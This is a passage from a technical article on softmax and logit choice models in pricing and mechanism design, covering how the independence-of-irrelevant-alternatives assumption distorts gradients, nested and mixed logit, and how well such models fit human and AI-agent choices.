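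|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue from buyers who stay | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Buyers the first item loses | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, buyers who take the twin | 11 | 22 |
| Revenue lost from buyers who leave | $11.11 | 0 |
| Net change | −$7.78 | +$3.33 |
| Slope of revenue per visitor | −0.78 | +0.33 |

The gradient has the wrong sign. A seller who follows the fitted softmax cuts both prices to about 0.87 and expects to earn 0.77 per visitor. The seller actually earns 0.58, down from 0.67 before the cut.

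Economists call the fraction of an item's lost buyers who switch to a particular rival the *diversion ratio*. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) defines it as a ratio of two price derivatives. Under softmax, it is the rival's share divided by the total share of everything except the item, so it equals 0.5 here. If the true ratio is D, the slope is 1/3 − 2.22 × (1 − D), so the softmax gradient has the wrong sign whenever D is above 0.85.

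### Which term carries the error

The direct term is 1/3 in both columns, so the error comes entirely from the response term, which is −1.11 under softmax and zero in the two-group population.

The covariance identity still holds for any set of positive choice probabilities, because they can be written as a softmax by taking log P(a) as β·u(a). It gives the exact gradient if ∇u is the slope of that utility. In the two-group population, raising the first price lowers the first item's log-probability at a rate of 6.67 and raises the twin's at the same rate. These slopes give a covariance of zero with revenue, which is correct. The ordinary model gets this wrong because it sets the twin's slope to zero when the twin's own price hasn't changed.

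The seller could also have avoided the error by fitting β to total sales. When both items have the same price, the seller loses no money if a buyer switches between them, so only the number of buyers who leave matters. A seller who tracked total sales would have found that nobody left.

### What nested and mixed logit change

The *nested logit* model groups similar options into nests, and the buyer picks a nest and then an option inside it. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 makes choices inside a nest 1/λ times as sharp as choices between nests. Differentiating the model splits the response term in two:

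∇F = E[∇u0] + β·Cov(ū0, ḡ) + (β/λ)·E[Cov(u0, ∇u | nest)].

Here ū0 and ḡ are the averages of u0 and ∇u within the chosen nest. At λ = 1 the two covariances sum to the ordinary covariance. With the twins in one nest and λ = 0.1, the seller's data imply β = 1.29 between nests. About 94% of the lost buyers then take the twin, and the slope is +0.19.

Refitting β with the nest in place helped, but adding the nest alone did not correct the slope's sign. If the seller keeps β = 10 for the choice between buying and refusing, the slope stays at −0.78 for every λ, because the same number of buyers leave.

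Nests also make the designer's job harder when outcomes can't be listed, because the probability of choosing a nest depends on that nest's own partition function raised to the power λ. The gradient formula doesn't contain this partition function, but a sampler needs it to choose between nests, and Langevin dynamics works only when no partition function is needed.

*Mixed logit* lets tastes vary from buyer to buyer, so the choice probabilities are an average of softmaxes. The two-group population above is one example. The gradient follows the rule already given for types, so a designer who samples types need only make tastes and sharpness part of each type. McFadden and Train proved in 2000 that such mixtures can approximate almost any pattern of choice by utility maximisers. *Optimal Pricing under Logit-Based Choice Model* (2026) shows that this flexibility is lost if every group reacts to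 prices in the same way. With two products, the ratio of the two cross-price effects is then the same at all prices, however many groups the model has.

Simulated markets show the same pattern as the twins. In *Scalable Nonparametric Demand Estimation in Differentiated Product Markets* (2026), a mixed logit with the wrong distribution of tastes estimated how demand for each product responds to its own price reasonably well, but it underestimated switching between products and overestimated how many lost buyers chose the outside option. Plain logit did substantially worse, especially on diversion ratios.

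The profit lost from this depends on what else is wrong. In *Why Customer Choice Models Matter*, Gerrits and Akkerman (2026) simulated a grocer that sets fees for six delivery slots. They computed the best fees under one choice model and let customers choose under another.

| How customers choose | Profit kept by fees from other models |
|---|---|
| One of four logit models, one of them nested | at least 96%, using another of the four |
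| Mixed logit | 65% to 78%, using logit or attraction models |
| Exact maximisation | 45% to 48%, using logit or attraction models |

Attraction models give each option a share in proportion to a weight, and one version also counts options that were withheld. Differences between customers and the amount of noise mattered a lot here, and nesting mattered little. A real grocer would probably lose less than these results suggest, because Gerrits and Akkerman didn't refit each wrong model to the customers' choices, and the models disagreed about how many customers buy at all.

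A designer can test IIA without a price experiment by asking people for their second choice. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) does this with books. It compares the share of people who picked book j first and book k second with the share each model predicts when j is removed. In the twins example, softmax predicts that half of the buyers would take the other item, whereas all of the keen buyers would.

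### How well softmax describes people

The running example's β of 10 is realistic for people. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites behavioural studies that estimate β to be between 4 and 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1.

But people don't seem to have the same sharpness in every game. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) fitted several models to 93,460 decisions in matrix games. Models in which a neural network set the noise level for each game predicted better than a softmax-based model with the same parameters for every game. If sharpness varies with the game, it also varies with the designer's θ, so the gradient needs the extra term Cov(u0, u)·∇β from the derivation.

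The evidence also supports noisy choice better than the equilibrium that economists build on it. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) found that adding softmax noise substantially improved a model in which players differ in how many steps they reason. The combined model also fitted better than quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone correctly predicts the probabilities of everyone else's choices. The fixed-point gradient for interacting agents relies on those correct predictions, so it is less well supported than the gradient for a single buyer.

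*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It uses published data on people playing twelve two-player games with two actions each, and adds 201,600 decisions in the same games from six OpenAI models of the GPT-5 series. For each pairing, it fits the ordinary logit equilibrium and a *correlated* variant. The variant lets the players' actions depend on one another, limits how much each player could gain by switching away from each action, and picks the most spread-out pattern of play within those limits. The paper measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between observed and predicted play, where 0 is a perfect match.

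| Who played | Fitted cases | Logit equilibrium | Correlated variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.0093 | 0.0040 |
| Two AI models | 432 | 0.243 | 0.235 |
| A person and an AI model | 144 | 0.089 | 0.100 |

The logit equilibrium already fits human play closely. A divergence of 0.0093 means that the predicted and observed probabilities of any set of outcomes differ by at most about 7 percentage points. The variant more than halves the divergence, but it uses four adjustable parameters per game to describe a pattern of play that has only three free numbers. The logit equilibrium has one parameter, the sharpness. Zhao and colleagues measured fit on the same data they used to set the parameters, so a designer can't tell from this comparison which model would better predict play under a new mechanism.

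The human–AI row needs the most care, since no person in it played against an AI model. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the frequencies of human choices by the frequencies of AI choices, which makes the two players independent by construction. The logit equilibrium also assumes independence, so part of its 11% advantage comes from how the data were constructed.

### How well it describes AI agents

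The larger difference in the table is between people and AI models. The logit equilibrium's divergence is 26 times as large for two AI models as for two people, which allows errors of up to 35 percentage points. The correlated variant barely helps. It did better in games with more actions, where it came out ahead in 111 of 147 comparisons and behind in 24, and it did better in all 56 comparisons in a three-player game. The logit equilibrium did well when models put nearly all their play on one exact equilibrium, which a high sharpness can reproduce.

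A language model picks each word by a softmax over internal scores, so its poor fit to softmax may seem odd. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tests whether those scores behave like utilities. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios by producing a single letter, without reasoning first. All twelve favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. For the seven models whose scores were visible, a quadratic utility explained 89% to 98% of the variation in score differences.

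Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Under IIA, the odds between the original two should have stayed the same. On their index, where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92, which correspond to the odds changing by factors of about 15 and 1.2. So the choice is an exact softmax for any one menu, but changing one option changes the scores of the others. As in the twin example, the designer wrongly assumes that ∇u is zero for options whose own terms haven't changed. The models were mostly small or some generations old, and models that reason before choosing may behave differently.

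*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a test close to the twin example on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. The task was to classify short texts, so each option was right or wrong and had no price. Under IIA, adding a paraphrase of the strongest wrong answer would have lowered the right answer's probability from 0.66 to about 0.49, but that probability fell only to 0.64. Almost all of the paraphrase's probability came from the answer it copied, though the paraphrase got only a third of their combined probability, whereas perfect twins would get half each. A second model, which scores each option separately, came much closer to IIA, and its accuracy fell faster than Jev's as the list grew to 255 options.

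A designer can still fit a sharpness to an AI agent, but should not expect the fitted value to hold in other settings. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats this value as a summary of how sharply choices respond to an assumed payoff formula, and does not compare it with human estimates.

### Agents that fall short of their best response

A designer may also assume that agents plan well when they plan over many steps. Kusaka and colleagues tested RE-HG, their method that fits a reward to the agent's behaviour, on agents that don't plan well. The agent was the heating controller in the eight-zone building from the last section. In addition, the researchers gave the designer wrong or superfluous descriptions of the controller's goals.

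| What departs from the theory | Designer's return with RE-HG |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −129.6 |
| Three little-used features held at wrong weights | −129.9 |
| Five features the controller doesn't care about | −130.9 |
| Three heaviest features held at their true weights | −141.4 |
| Controller plans with too few iterations | −127.9 |
| Controller reacts 5% too weakly | −123.3 |
| Controller reacts 35% too weakly | −99.7 |
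| *Response term left out, for comparison* | −153.2 |

Holding the features with the largest true weights at those weights did more damage than holding other features at wrong weights. One of the large-weight features is the office whose weight made the true response term dominate everything else, so holding it at its correct value probably brought that problem back.

Kusaka and colleagues also gave an oracle the controller's true reward. It scored between −154 and −152 with the weakly reacting controllers, because its calculation treated their responses as optimal. RE-HG fitted a reward to what the controllers did, which partly corrected for this error. The improvement from −129.6 to −99.7 doesn't mean that worse agents are easier to steer, because the designer's objective also penalizes the controller's energy use. A controller that reacts weakly probably uses less energy.

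These are all mild departures from softmax. The weakly reacting agent is still a linear controller with Gaussian noise, and a slightly different reward can nearly explain its behavior. An agent that violated IIA would be a harder test, but the building experiments don't include one.

### When softmax is only a smoothing device

Designers such as Ma and colleagues, who use softmax only in training, can reply that they never meant it to describe how agents choose. IIA then does little harm, because it applies within a single type. If a buyer values both twins at 1.2 and each costs 1, then at β = 100 the buyer is about 500 million times as likely to take a given twin as to refuse both. A small price rise on one twin therefore moves such buyers to the other. Substitution across the population comes from the spread of types, as in a mixed logit.

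Near copies of a menu entry still distort training while β is low. A hundred identical entries together have a hundred times the weight of one, which has the same effect as adding log(100)/β to the utility of a single entry. This addition is 0.29 at β = 16 and 0.009 at β = 512.

The reply holds for a truthful mechanism in which software picks each agent's favourite outcome exactly. It fails if buyers choose for themselves, with noise, because the best price then depends on their true sharpness.

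Truthfulness also depends on assumptions. In *Long-term causal effects of economic mechanisms on agent incentives*, Toulis and Parkes (2018) list rational agents, no collusion and correctly modelled types among them, and call such assumptions strong or untestable in practice. For example, colluding bidders in a second-price auction can have one of them bid high while the rest stay out. If the auction is one round of many, bidders have a reason to bid low and wait.

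A designer also needs a distribution of types, and estimating it from past sales with a plain softmax reintroduces IIA before training starts. In the twin example, the designer would estimate that every visitor values each item at 1. A seller who then assumed that visitors maximise exactly would charge just under 1 and expect all of them to buy, but only two thirds would, and those buyers would have paid far more.
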